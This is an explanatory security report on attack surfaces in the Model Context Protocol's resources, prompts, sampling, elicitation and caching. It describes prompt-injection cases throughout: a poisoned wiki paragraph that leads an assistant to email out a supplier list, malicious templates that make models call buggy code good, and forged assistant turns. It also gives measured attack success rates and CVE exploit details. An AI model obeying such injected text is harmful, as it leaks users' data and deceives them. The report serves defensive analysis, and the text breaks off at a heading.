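# Security risks of the Model Context Protocol's features beyond tools (resources, prompts, roots, elicitation and sampling)

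## How the Model Context Protocol works and what servers can do besides offering tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Developers have since written MCP servers that access local files, databases, GitHub repositories and WhatsApp messages. The maintainers' July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month across their main development kits. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication between AI services and warns that adoption has grown faster than work on its security.

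Tools, the protocol's best-known feature, are functions on a server that an AI model can call, for example to search the web or edit a file. A server can also supply data and ready-made messages, get a list of directories to work in from the application, request information from the user, and have the user's model write text for it. These features give whoever controls the server more ways to insert instructions into the model's input or mislead the user.

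### One request from start to finish

An exchange over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application the user works in, such as Claude Code. Inside the host, each client manages the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. The server is a program outside the host. It may run on the user's computer or on the internet, and anyone may have written it.

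Suppose a user asks an assistant for flights to Lisbon, and the host is connected to a flight-search server. The client has already fetched the server's list of tools, each with a description by the server's author, and the host has put those descriptions into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its reply. The host adds the user's question, and the model outputs a request to call the search tool with "Lisbon" as the destination. The host should then ask the user for permission, because the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) lists explicit consent before any tool call among its principles. The client then sends the call in JSON-RPC, a standard format by which one program asks another to run a function. The server looks up the flights and returns a result, the host adds that result to the context, and the model writes an answer from it. If the server needs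 more information first, such as the travel dates, it returns a question instead of a result, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Since July 2026 the protocol's name for this has been a multi round-trip request.

In that exchange, text from the server entered the model's context twice, once as the tool description and once as the result. The server received only a destination from the conversation. This limit follows the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), under which servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host must enforce those boundaries. But the host also gathers material from all its clients for the model, and the protocol lets the application's developers decide how to manage that context. Text from two unconnected servers can therefore end up side by side in the same model's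 context.

### Resources, prompts, roots, elicitation and sampling

The Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024), from the protocol's first revision, sets out a "control hierarchy" for what servers offer. Users control prompts, the application controls resources, and the model controls tools. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) keeps this division. The hierarchy does not cover roots, elicitation or sampling, because clients offer these features and servers request them.

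| Feature | What it does | Offered by | Who decides when to use it | Which way the data flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Supplies data such as file contents or Git history, each item under its own address (a URI) | Server | The host application | From the server to the host, and from there into the model's context |
| Prompts | Supplies message templates, often as slash commands or menu options | Server | The user | From the server to the host, and from there into the conversation with the model |
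| Roots | Tells the server which directories or files to work in | Client | The client | From the host to the server |
| Elicitation | Puts a server's question to the user, by a form in the client (form mode) or a web page (URL mode) | Client | The client, which can decline to pass the question on | Question from server to user, answer from user to server |
| Sampling | Has the host's model generate text from a prompt that the server wrote | Client | The client, preferably with the user's approval | Prompt from server to model, generated text from model to server |

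A file-management server might use elicitation to ask the user "Delete 3 files?" before it acts, an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post. In elicitation's URL mode, the user's answers go straight to a web page without passing through the client, so the Model Context Protocol's *Client Concepts* recommends it for passwords and similar secrets. Körbächer (2026) writes in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that sampling "borrowed the client's model", so a server's author who wants a document summarised halfway through a task does not have to pay for access to their own model.

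On the web, clients send requests and servers answer them, and defenders have decades of experience with that arrangement. MCP often reverses it by having servers send requests to clients, which NSA analysts believe opens attack paths that are not well understood.

Having "control" of a feature in the hierarchy also doesn't usually mean controlling its content. A user who picks a slash command decides when to send the template, but the server's author decided what is in it. An application that attaches a resource chooses the item but not the text inside. With sampling, the server writes the prompt, and with elicitation, it writes the question that the user sees. Roots are the exception because the host supplies the content, but the server may not keep to the directories on the list.

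### Capability declaration

None of the five features is compulsory. Each client or server states which optional features it supports in a capability declaration. Up to the November 2025 revision, the two sides exchanged declarations once, in an opening handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), a client can list `roots`, `sampling` and `elicitation`, a server can list `resources`, `prompts` and `tools`, and each side may use only what both have negotiated. The current architecture has no handshake, and the client instead attaches its declaration to every request.

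A client that doesn't declare sampling should therefore never receive a sampling request, and the same goes for elicitation and roots. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* explicitly prohibits servers from sending requests for features the client hasn't declared. For elicitation, the client also lists the modes it supports, and an empty entry means it supports only form mode.

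The simplest defence for a host's developer is to declare only the capabilities the application needs. This has two limits. First, a library may declare a capability by default. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Support for MCP client features*, the client in the official Go development kit always has a roots capability. Some hosts therefore probably declare roots without their developers having thought about it. Second, the check may run on the server. In the Ruby kit, as the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes, the server's own code returns an error when it needs a capability that the client did not declare. That catches an honest developer's mistake, but an attacker who runs the server can delete the check. An undeclared sampling request from such a server then fails only if the client has no code to answer it, or has code to refuse it.

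### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes an attacker who slips a document into a company's knowledge base. When an employee asks the assistant an unrelated question, the host retrieves the document as background. The document contains an instruction to delete a database, and the model issues the command. The survey attributes this weakness to the fact that many MCP implementations keep context, metadata and instructions together without strong isolation.

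Any feature that passes text to the model can carry injected instructions. Gaire and colleagues use the term "cross-primitive escalation" for cases where a feature that can only read leads to an action by a feature that can write. Hugging Face's *MCP Course* lesson teaches that resources typically present lower security risks than tools because they are read-only. That is true of their direct effects, but the lesson leaves out what the model may do with its tools after reading a resource.

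A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone without authority tricks into misusing its own. The NSA's paper describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a host to two servers, a trusted one with access to the user's WhatsApp messages and a malicious one without it. Text in the malicious server's tool descriptions made the host fetch messages through the trusted server and expose them, without notifying the user or asking for approval. The malicious server did not have to break into WhatsApp, because it used prompt injection to exploit the access the host already had. The same paper describes a similar risk with GitHub, where a user's blanket permission let malicious or compromised tools copy content from private repositories into public ones.

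The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy problem" more narrowly, for attacks on MCP proxy servers, which stand between a client and another service. The older, broader sense, which covers the WhatsApp case, fits the five features better.

### Who the attacker is

The threat model that suits these features assumes that the host's developers mean well and that nobody has tampered with the model, although the model may still treat data as instructions. It does not trust the server, which can become malicious in several ways.

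A server may be malicious from the start. Gaire and colleagues describe developers who publish deceptive servers, and others who register servers or tools that mimic trusted ones so that calls go to the wrong one. A careful user has some chance of noticing the deception by inspecting the server before installing it.

Inspecting a server helps less if the server changes afterwards. An attacker may take over the maintainer's update channel, or the author may have planned the change from the start. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server presented harmless instructions at installation and replaced them after its second use. According to NSA analysts, a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, and users often do not learn of the change.

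The remaining possibility is that a benign server passes on hostile content. For example, a server that fetches email will also fetch an attacker's email. The attacker does not need to know about MCP or have access to the server, and an audit of the server's code would find nothing wrong. Trusting the server's author helps a good deal against the first possibility but does not protect against this one.

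Some well-known MCP problems lie outside this model, including stolen access tokens and CVE-2025-49596. The latter is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run code on the tester's machine until version 0.14.1 fixed it. Such problems would exist without any of the five features and call for conventional security work.

### The dated revisions

The maintainers name each revision of the specification by its date. For the five features the changes were these:

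- **2024-11-05:** The first revision introduced resources, prompts, roots and sampling, and the Model Context Protocol page on sampling already recommended a human who can deny requests.
- **2025-03-26:** The Model Context Protocol (2025) text of March kept sampling conditional on the client's declaration; the revision also deprecated the older method of connecting to remote servers.
- **2025-06-18:** The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June added elicitation and a page of security best practices, and the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info also lists links to resources.
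- **2025-11-25:** The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for November added URL mode to elicitation, tool calls to sampling, and icons that servers can attach to resources and prompts.
- **2026-07-28:** The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecated roots and sampling and replaced requests that the server initiates with multi round-trip requests.

Older revisions of the protocol remain usable after a new one is released. The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) allows a server to support both the 2025 handshake and the newer style on the same endpoint, and two programs that support only an older revision continue to work under its rules. Roots and sampling stay in the protocol for at least twelve months after their deprecation. An attack developed against a 2025 revision may therefore still apply to software in use today.

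### What SHOULD and MUST mean, and whom they bind

The MCP specification follows a convention from internet standards that gives certain words a fixed meaning when they are written in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The words have these meanings only where they appear in capitals.

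Sampling shows why the choice between MUST and SHOULD matters. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) text of June 2025, a client that supports sampling MUST declare it, but there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a request. Applications SHOULD also let users view and edit the prompt before it goes to the model and review the output before the server gets it. A host could pass every prompt straight to the model and still claim to conform, provided its developers had a reason to skip these steps. The Model Context Protocol overview of November 2025 states that "Users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests", which looks stricter, but that "must" is in lower case. The same page concedes that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends, with a SHOULD, that implementers build consent into their applications. NSA quotes the statement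 about enforcement and adds that some implementations cannot record users' approvals.

Servers must not send requests that the client has not declared or use undeclared modes of elicitation. Even though these rules are MUSTs, on their own they work only if the server intends to obey, and the server is the suspected party in the threat model above. The Model Context Protocol page on multi round-trip requests places four duties on clients in its basic workflow, and none of them is to reject a request of a kind that the client did not declare. The rules on servers tell honest developers what to build and give a client clear grounds for refusing a message, but somebody still has to write the refusal into the client.

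Under the July 2026 authorization rules, when a login service's reply names its issuer, the client MUST check that name against the one on record before exchanging the reply for access. The check runs in the client, where the party at the other end can't tamper with it. The comparable client-side safeguards for sampling are human review, an editable prompt and inspection of the output, but each is only a SHOULD in the June 2025 specification.

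## Resources as a route for injected instructions, from November 2024

Hosts read a server's resources, such as source files, logs and database schemas, mainly to give a model context. Anyone who can write text into a resource may therefore be able to insert instructions into the model's input.

### How a resource reaches the model

The client first requests a list of the server's resources. According to Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), each entry has an address (the URI) and a name, and may also have a title, a description, icons, a size and a MIME type, which is a standard label for the kind of file. The server sends the contents, as text or encoded binary data, only after the client makes a second request, `resources/read`, with the resource's URI. The host then decides whether to put the contents into the model's context. Names and descriptions may enter the context earlier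 if the host gives the model the list to choose from.

The host determines who chooses which resources to include. The specification gives examples, including a menu for the user, a search function, and automatic inclusion based on a rule or the model's selection, but requires none of them. The November 2025 version left the choice just as open. A host's developers could therefore replace a menu with automatic inclusion in an update and still conform to the specification, but users would lose the chance to leave a document out.

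Even when users pick resources from a menu, they may get more than they picked, because a server may return several items for one read request. The specification's example is a directory, where one request could return the contents of several files.

A server with thousands of files can publish a URI template, such as `file:///{path}`, instead of listing them all, and whoever fills in the path chooses the resource. A client can also subscribe to a resource. Since July 2026 it does this with a `subscriptions/listen` request, which replaced the older subscribe and unsubscribe requests, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. When the resource changes, the server sends a notice with the URI, and the client reads the resource again. A user who checked the resource before attaching it may never see the changed version.

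Tools can also return resources. A resource link gives only a URI, which the host may read later. An embedded resource arrives with its contents inside the tool's result, without a separate read request, so a host that reviews resources only when it reads them will miss it.

| Route | What the server supplies | Who sets it off | When the text can reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Names, descriptions and URIs | The host | At once, if the host shows the model the list |
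| Reading | Contents of one or more items | The user, a rule in the host, or the model | When the host adds the contents to the context |
| URI template | A pattern with a blank | Whoever fills in the blank | After the read that follows |
| Subscription | A notice of a change | The server, once the client has subscribed | After the host reads the resource again |
| Embedded resource | Contents inside a tool result | The model, by calling the tool | With the tool result |
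| Resource link | A URI inside a tool result | The model, by calling the tool | The URI with the result, the contents after a read |

The July 2026 revision also lets a server respond to a read request by asking for more input. Opening a document can now lead to a question for the user, so reading is less passive than it was in 2024.

### From a document to an unwanted action

Suppose a company runs a non-malicious server that offers its wiki pages as resources, and its AI assistant also has a tool for sending email. A contractor who can edit the page on supplier payments adds a paragraph telling AI assistants to send the supplier list to an outside address. Weeks later, an employee attaches the page and asks when the next payment is due. The client requests the page, the server returns it unchanged, and the host places its text in the model's context with the employee's question. If the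 model treats the contractor's paragraph as an instruction, it outputs a call to the email tool. The employee can still stop the message if the host shows her the call and she notices the address. If she has given blanket approval for email, the message is sent without her review.

The poisoned knowledge base attack that Gaire and colleagues describe works the same way and ends with a deleted database. A malicious server has more options than the contractor because it can return a clean page the first time and a hostile one later, or send the hostile version only to chosen users.

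Gaire and colleagues warn that malicious content can persist across sessions and agents through shared files. In the wiki example, an assistant that saved its summary to another page could copy the instruction there, and the next assistant to read that page would be exposed to it too.

Letting the user select resources only partly protects against injected instructions. The employee chose the right page for her question, but that page contained the hostile paragraph. Selection does protect users who never attach the page, whereas a host that retrieves documents by itself might include it when answering an unrelated question.

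A provenance label, which records where a piece of text came from, has a similar gap. The host knows which connection supplied each resource and can show this to the user and the model. Here the label would accurately name the company wiki, which could make the page seem trustworthy. A better label would name the contractor, but the specification's standard fields for a resource don't include an author. Gaire and colleagues recommend provenance records or audit trails so that each item in the context can be verified before the model acts. These would help investigators afterwards and would expose a forged page, but they would not expose this one because the contractor had permission to edit it.

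Content scanning is difficult because a company wiki is full of legitimate instructions. Gaire and colleagues argue that a traditional firewall cannot interpret the meaning of a JSON-RPC message and that a model's safety filter cannot predict what a tool call will lead to. A scanner built to detect injected instructions should do better than a firewall, but it still has to distinguish "send the list to accounts" written for staff from the same words written for an assistant. In 2026, researchers ran controlled experiments to measure how often models and filters fail at this.

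A size limit can stop a server from filling the context until the user's own words are a tiny part of it, or from running up the user's bill, but it will not stop an injection that fits in one sentence. The host has to measure the whole reply it receives, because one read may return many items. It can't rely on the size in the listing, which is optional and supplied by the server.

In the wiki example, the email tool is a more promising place to intervene. Gaire and colleagues report that human approval is the primary, and often the only, defence against such actions. A host could cancel blanket approvals once it has read outside text, or withhold tools that send data. Either measure would make the host somewhat less convenient to use, but wouldn't depend on recognising the hostile paragraph.

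### Path traversal in servers that read files

Resources also let requesters attack honest servers. A server that turns a URI into a file path may return files its author never meant to share. The usual technique is path traversal, in which the requester adds ".." (meaning "go up one directory") to the path as many times as needed to leave the intended folder. The attacker may be another user of the same server. Where the model can choose URIs, someone with no access to the server may also attack it by planting an instruction in a document telling the model to send the request.

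The July 2026 specification says that servers MUST validate all resource URIs and MUST sanitise file paths when they serve `file://` resources. A guide by Snyk, a security company, shows how a developer can get this wrong in a few lines. Its example server has a URI template for workflow files, with a placeholder for the name. The code decodes the name, joins it to the workflow folder and adds `.yaml`. A slash can be encoded in a URI as `%2F`, so a template that stops at a literal slash lets the encoded one through, and the decoding step turns it back into a slash. The fixed ending limits the damage to `.yaml` files, but many handlers would not have this limit.

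Few public vulnerability records seem to name a resource handler. Three examples from 2026 are two path traversals and a flaw that can make a server hang.

Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, had the encoded form of the flaw. According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, a logged-in user could send a `resources/read` request with an encoded traversal sequence in the filename (CVE-2026-7646). The server would return other users' uploads, its database, its environment variables or the secret it uses to sign login tokens. IBM scores the flaw at 6.5 out of 10, counting only the loss of confidentiality. That may understate the severity, because anyone with the signing secret could probably forge other people's logins. The flaw affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.3, and IBM advises upgrading to 1.11.0 and offers no workaround. The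 same bulletin lists six other flaws, none in resource reading.

The second case is ZMCPTools, a smaller project whose server offers its logs as resources. VulDB's *ZachHandley ZMCPTools 0.2.2 Path Traversal* traces the flaw to code that took a directory name from the URI and built a path without checking that the result stayed inside the log folder. A requester could read any file that the server's process could access. No fixed version existed when the finder reported the flaw, and *CVE-2026-7445 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the exploit as public.

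The third flaw was in the official TypeScript development kit, so it could affect servers whose own code had no mistakes. Docker's *CVE-2026-0621* reproduces the advisory. To match a URI against a template, the kit generated a search pattern with one repetition nested inside another. Certain URIs made the matching code try a huge number of ways to divide the text, which took all the processor's time and hung the server for every client. Only servers with templates that accept a list of values in one blank were vulnerable. Version 1.25.2 changed the pattern. For servers that cannot upgrade, the advisory suggests avoiding such templates, adding timeouts and rate limits, and checking URIs before processing them.

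FastMCP, another development kit, had a related error in code that builds web addresses for outside services. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32871* describes parameter values that let a request reach beyond the intended part of a service, with the server's own login details attached. The record does not mention resource reads, but the cause is much the same. Version 3.2.0 fixed the error.

The official Python kit now rejects some unsafe values by default. Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety* lists these as paths that climb out of their starting directory, absolute paths, and null bytes, which can confuse code that handles filenames. The kit checks the decoded value, so encoding the slash no longer gets a path through. It also checks whole path segments, so it accepts a harmless version range such as `v1.0..v2.0`. The documentation calls these checks a "heuristic pre-filter" because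 they don't take into account which folder the developer wants to expose. For files, it recommends a function called `safe_join`, which resolves the full path and refuses any that ends up outside a named folder, including through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). Developers who use the kit's lower-level interface have to call the default checks in their own code.

URI validation is probably the most dependable mitigation for resources, because the server's developer can state exactly which folder is allowed and ordinary code can enforce it. It does not stop the wiki attack, where the URI was valid.

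### Clients that fetch an address the server supplied

A resource's address (URI) can also put a client at risk. If the address begins with `https://`, the specification allows the client to fetch the resource straight from the web without going through the server. The server still supplied the address, which could point inside the user's own network. Fetching it would then be server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a trusted machine to send a request to a system that the attacker cannot reach. An individual draft by Mohiuddin, submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, lists typical targets, including internal services, programs that listen only on the local machine, and cloud providers' metadata services, which can expose login credentials.

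With a resource, the reply to the forged request would go to the host, not the attacker's server. The request alone may do harm, because some internal systems act on a request as soon as they receive it. To obtain the data, the attacker would need another step, such as an injected instruction that makes the model pass the reply to a tool on the malicious server.

The security section of the specification's resource page contains five rules. Two explicitly apply to servers, and none requires a client to check an `https://` address before fetching it.

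The documented failures concern login metadata, where a client also fetches an address that the server sent. A personal blog by felixbillieres describes how a server could refuse a request and include a metadata address in its refusal. The official Python and TypeScript clients then fetched the address without checking that it belonged to the server's domain. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45609* (2026) records a similar fault in a security library for Spring AI, a Java framework. The library left out checks that MCP's security guidance makes mandatory. The fault affected installations that let clients register automatically, and version 0.1.9 fixed it. Miggo's *SSRF in remote MCP server authentication discovery* found that a project's discovery code checked neither the supplied address nor the one it redirected to. The project already had functions for such checks, but the discovery code did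 not call them, and comments beside the requests described the addresses as trusted.

A host that fetches `https://` resources with equally few checks would have the same weakness, though these records include no attack through a resource. The simplest protection is for the host to read every resource through the server, since direct fetching is optional.

Hosts that do fetch directly need more than a list of forbidden addresses. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an MCP server for fetching web pages that tried to block local addresses but missed one because the URL parser had rewritten it in a different notation. Mohiuddin's draft treats a fetch as vulnerable unless the program validates the resolved IP address, the numerical address it will connect to. The Miggo case shows that the program must also repeat this check after every redirect.

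### Names, file types, audiences and priorities

The server writes everything in a resource's listing. In the March 2025 Model Context Protocol specification, the example entry has a URI, a name, a description and a MIME type. The July 2026 example adds a display title and icons. Servers can also attach annotations giving the resource's intended audience (the user or the assistant), the time it last changed, and its importance on a scale from 0 to 1.

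The specification calls annotations hints, and suggests that clients use them to filter resources and decide which to include in the context. If a host includes resources automatically, the server can therefore influence which ones it includes. A malicious server can give its own document a recent modification date and a priority of 1, which the specification describes as "effectively required". If the host ranks resources from all its servers together, the malicious document may displace more useful ones. Marking a resource as intended only for the assistant could be worse, because a host that takes the label literally might put the text into the model's context without showing it to the user.

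A resource's URI, icon and MIME type can also mislead. A `file://` URI looks like a file on the user's disk, but under the specification such resources need not correspond to a real filesystem. A remote server can therefore offer its own text as `file:///project/README.md`. An icon might imitate a well-known company's, and if the client loads it from the web, it contacts another address supplied by the server. A false MIME type matters when the host uses it to decide how to display a file. A page labelled as plain text but containing active web code is harmless in a viewer that shows only text, but perhaps not in one that guesses the format.

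Provenance labels work better here than against hostile content, if the host writes them. Showing the connected server's name beside every resource would expose the false README, as long as the server cannot edit that name. A host can ignore priorities, or compare them only among resources from the same server. It should determine each resource's type from its data and never hide from the user anything it gives to the model. The specification permits all of this because clients don't have to follow the annotations.

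### Caching since July 2026

The July 2026 revision added instructions for caching, which means keeping a copy of a reply to avoid asking for it again. A server must now attach two fields to every completed list of resources and every completed read. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the reply as fresh, and `cacheScope` is either "private" or "public". The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a cache to serve a public reply to anyone, but to reuse a private reply only for the same authorisation. In practice, each access token needs its own cache for private replies.

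A private resource mistakenly labeled public can leak through a shared cache. Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, reach a payroll server through a shared gateway, a program that forwards requests from many clients. Ana's client reads the resource `payroll://me/latest`. The server checks her token and returns her payslip, but mistakenly labels it public and cacheable for an hour. The gateway stores the reply under the request type and URI, as the caching rules provide. Ten minutes later, Ben's client requests the same URI, and the gateway returns Ana's payslip. The specification requires servers to apply proper access controls and forbids them to rely on the `cacheScope` label alone, but the server can't check Ben's access because it never receives his request.

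Addresses such as "me" or "latest" are the most exposed because everyone uses the same ones. A list can also leak if the server limits it to the documents each user may open but labels it public. The gateway may then show the titles of confidential documents to people who cannot read them.

McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal behind these fields, made `cacheScope` compulsory because there was "no safe default". But according to a comment in the proposal's schema, a missing value defaults to "public". A gateway developer who followed the comment would share replies whose server had not stated whether they were safe to share. The official kits described in Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, for Python, and *Caching*, for PHP, default to "private" and a cache lifetime of zero milliseconds, so a developer has to choose to share something.

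Resource reads were added to the proposal late. mcpkit's *List TTL Migration*, written for users of another development kit, notes that the proposal originally covered only four kinds of list and that the security section was added on 14 May 2026. The maintainers locked the release candidate a week later. Adding resource reads made a wrong label considerably more serious, because the contents of a resource often belong to one person, while lists of tools are often the same for everybody. A gateway's operator can avoid the problem by never sharing the results of reads between users, whatever the label, since the rules allow a public reply to be shared but do not require it.

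Caching can also prolong an injection. If the wiki's owner deletes the contractor's paragraph, a client with a day-long copy may go on giving the old page to its model until the next day. If the copy is labelled public, a gateway may give it to the whole company. A change notice cancels the copy, but only if the client has subscribed and the server sends one. McCaffrey considers an excessively long `ttlMs` a minimal risk, since clients can ignore it or fetch again when they suspect a change. That is reasonable for an outdated list of tools, but a client with a poisoned page usually has no reason to suspect anything.

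The field has a minimum of zero and no maximum. Clients may also use an expired copy when refreshing it fails, so they could keep using a compromised server's last replies after an administrator takes it offline. Hosts can prevent this by setting their own maximum age for copies and deleting all copies from a server when someone disconnects or blocks it.

### MCP Apps and resources made of HTML

MCP Apps, an official extension to the protocol, lets a resource be an interactive page, such as a form or a dashboard, that the host displays inside the conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate post, a tool declares its HTML template in advance, so the host can fetch and review it before anything runs. The host then shows the page in a sandboxed iframe, which the browser isolates from the rest of the application. To take an action, such as calling a tool, the page sends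 a message to the host, and the request goes through the same consent process as an ordinary tool call.

The sandbox protects the host from the page's code, but the page can still deceive the user. *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri) describes an attack by stored cross-site scripting, an old web problem. An attacker uses a tool to save text containing a script, for instance in a customer record. When another user opens the record in an MCP App, the page inserts the text without neutralising it, and the script runs inside the frame. The script can't take over the AI application, but it can show a fake password prompt and send the attacker any data visible in the panel.

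The three researchers work for Akamai, which sells protection for such systems. They published their analysis before the final specification, and they illustrate the attack but report no incident. Still, the mechanism is well understood from ordinary websites, and nothing about an AI application would prevent it.

Advance review does not help much in the customer-record case, because the template the host inspected was clean and the script arrived later with the data. The server's developer has to prevent the attack by displaying stored text as text, which Akamai's researchers also recommend. Review is more useful against a malicious server, which can put a deceptive form in the template, where a reviewer can see it. The reviewer still has to judge whether the form is honest, since a banking app may have a proper reason to ask for an account number.

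A host can also block the frame's internet connections. A script could then not send stolen data directly, so the attacker would have to use a tool call, which the user may see and refuse. The false form could still appear. The host could draw a clear border and the server's name outside the frame, where the page cannot alter them, so that users at least know whose form they are filling in.

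## Prompt templates that servers write and users send, from November 2024

A prompt is a request that the server's author writes in advance and the host sends to the model when a user picks it, often as a slash command. An instruction hidden in a prompt therefore looks like part of the user's own request. Resources mostly supply background material, so an instruction hidden in one is separate from the user's request, and the model may follow the request instead.

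### From a slash command to a message in the user's name

The client first sends a `prompts/list` request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026), each entry in the reply has a name and may have a title, a description, icons and a list of arguments for the user to fill in. The reply does not include the template's text. To get the text, the client sends `prompts/get` with the prompt's name and argument values, and the server returns a list of finished messages.

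Each message has a role, either "user" or "assistant", and contains text, an image, audio, a link to a resource or an embedded resource. The server sets both the role and the content, and the protocol has no separate role for server-written text. In the official Python SDK, a prompt function that returns a string produces a user message, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

The specification's example is a prompt called `code_review`. Suppose a developer, Mara, uses a malicious server that offers it. Her host shows the title "Request Code Review" and describes the prompt as an analysis of code quality. She selects it and pastes in a function that handles refunds. A legitimate server would return one user message asking the model to review this Python code, followed by her function. This server adds a final sentence instructing the model to always respond that the code is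 good. Mara doesn't see that sentence unless the host displays the finished message. The model responds that the function is good, and she releases it with a bug.

Nothing in this exchange needs a tool, so the host never asks Mara for permission. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same added sentence as their example of "in-task distortion", which changes how the model does the user's task. Their other variant, "extra-task injection", adds an unrelated job, such as emailing an attacker the information the model has about the user. That job needs a tool, so the user can refuse it if the host asks for approval.

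### How often models followed a malicious template

Zhao and colleagues built a server that distorts the user's request in this way and ran it 15 times for each pairing of host and model. They report no results for this server on Cursor, a code editor they used for other attacks.

| Model | Host | How the host passed on the template | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Desktop | As a text file | 93.3% |
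| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Desktop | As a text file | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | fast-agent | In the user's input | 0% |
| GPT-4o | fast-agent | In the user's input | 100% |
| o3 | fast-agent | In the user's input | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fast-agent | In the user's input | 0% |

The paper gives an average of 46.7%, but these six figures average 61.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4 followed the template in 14 of 15 attempts when it arrived as a file, but never when it arrived as the user's own words. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the packaging and report that additional experiments confirmed its effect. However, two other models followed the template every time in fast-agent, which puts it in the user's input, so doing this is not a general defence. All five models date from 2025 or earlier and the test used a single malicious server, so the rates are a poor guide to current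 products. The finding that packaging matters is probably more durable, and it means that the role a server assigns to text does not determine how the model treats it, because the host can repackage the text.

### Forged assistant messages

A server's author can also write messages in the assistant's role. These can show the model what a good answer looks like, but a malicious author can use them to invent a conversation, such as one in which the model has already asked the user for permission to delete files and received it. The model then continues from this false record. If the host displays the forged messages in the same style as genuine replies, they may mislead the user too.

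Zhao and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for forged assistant turns, so their results do not show how well the technique works. A host can prevent it fairly easily by rejecting assistant messages from servers, or by turning them into quoted text inside a single message that names the server. However, some legitimate templates would then lose their worked examples.

### Hostile text in the arguments

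The server in Mara's case does not have to be malicious. If she pastes in code from a stranger's repository, a comment in that code may contain an instruction for the model. A benign `code_review` server would copy the comment into the message with the rest of the code, and the model would receive the whole message in the user's role.

Under the specification, servers SHOULD validate prompt arguments, and all implementations MUST "carefully validate all prompt inputs and outputs" to prevent injection, but the specification doesn't explain how. Validation works well when an argument has a narrow form, such as a date or a choice from a short list, because ordinary code can reject everything else. A code-review prompt can't be restricted this way because it has to accept arbitrary code, including comments. The server can put clear markers around the pasted text and tell the model to treat it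 as data, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

Arguments also carry information from the user to the server. Each argument can have a description, which a malicious author can use to ask for more information than the task requires. Zhao and colleagues got Claude Desktop to display a form requesting unnecessary sensitive information, though they did not measure how many people would fill it in. The server can also suggest values as the user types. A suggestion may contain a misspelt web address or a slanted phrase, which goes into the final prompt as the user's own choice if the user accepts it.

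### Templates that change, and templates with similar names

Mara may have used `code_review` safely for months before its author added the extra sentence, and the protocol gives her no dependable warning of the change. A server that declares `listChanged` SHOULD notify subscribed clients when its list of prompts changes, but an author can rewrite a template without changing its name, description or arguments. The list then stays the same, so the protocol doesn't call for a notification.

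Since July 2026, the list of prompts also MUST NOT vary between connections, although it may vary with the caller's authorisation. The page on prompts has no equivalent rule for the messages themselves, so a malicious server could send clean text to a security researcher's account and hostile text to a customer's without breaking the rule on lists.

If two servers each offer a `code_review` command and the host's menu shows only the command's name, users have to guess which one they are picking. Displaying the server's name beside each command helps, provided the host uses the name the user gave the connection, because a server can give itself a misleading name. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an impostor called "official-paypal-server", listed beside the genuine "paypal-mcp-server".

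Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tested a related case in Cursor. They created a "Reset Context" command that overlapped with the built-in one and added an instruction to call a tool that reveals credentials. Cursor made the forbidden call in all 15 attempts. The result shows that a familiar command name offers no protection once an imitation is available. It does not show that a remote server could displace a built-in command, because the researchers defined theirs as users of the editor.

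### Whether picking a command amounts to consent

The user's selection is arguably enough as a safeguard, because nothing from the template enters the conversation until the user has connected the server, opened the menu and chosen the command. A poisoned template also reaches only the users who run it, while tool descriptions reach the model for everyone who connects the server, and this considerably limits the number of victims.

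Users choose a prompt by its name and description, and the client usually fetches the text afterwards, so choosing a prompt does not tell them what they are sending. Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2024) called prompts "user-controlled" without explaining how far the control went. The current Model Context Protocol page adds that the term refers to who decides when the prompt is used, "not who authors its content". On that reading, the user has consented to the timing. The page also lets developers offer prompts through any kind of interface, so a conforming host might not require users to select a prompt at all.

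### Showing the full text before sending it

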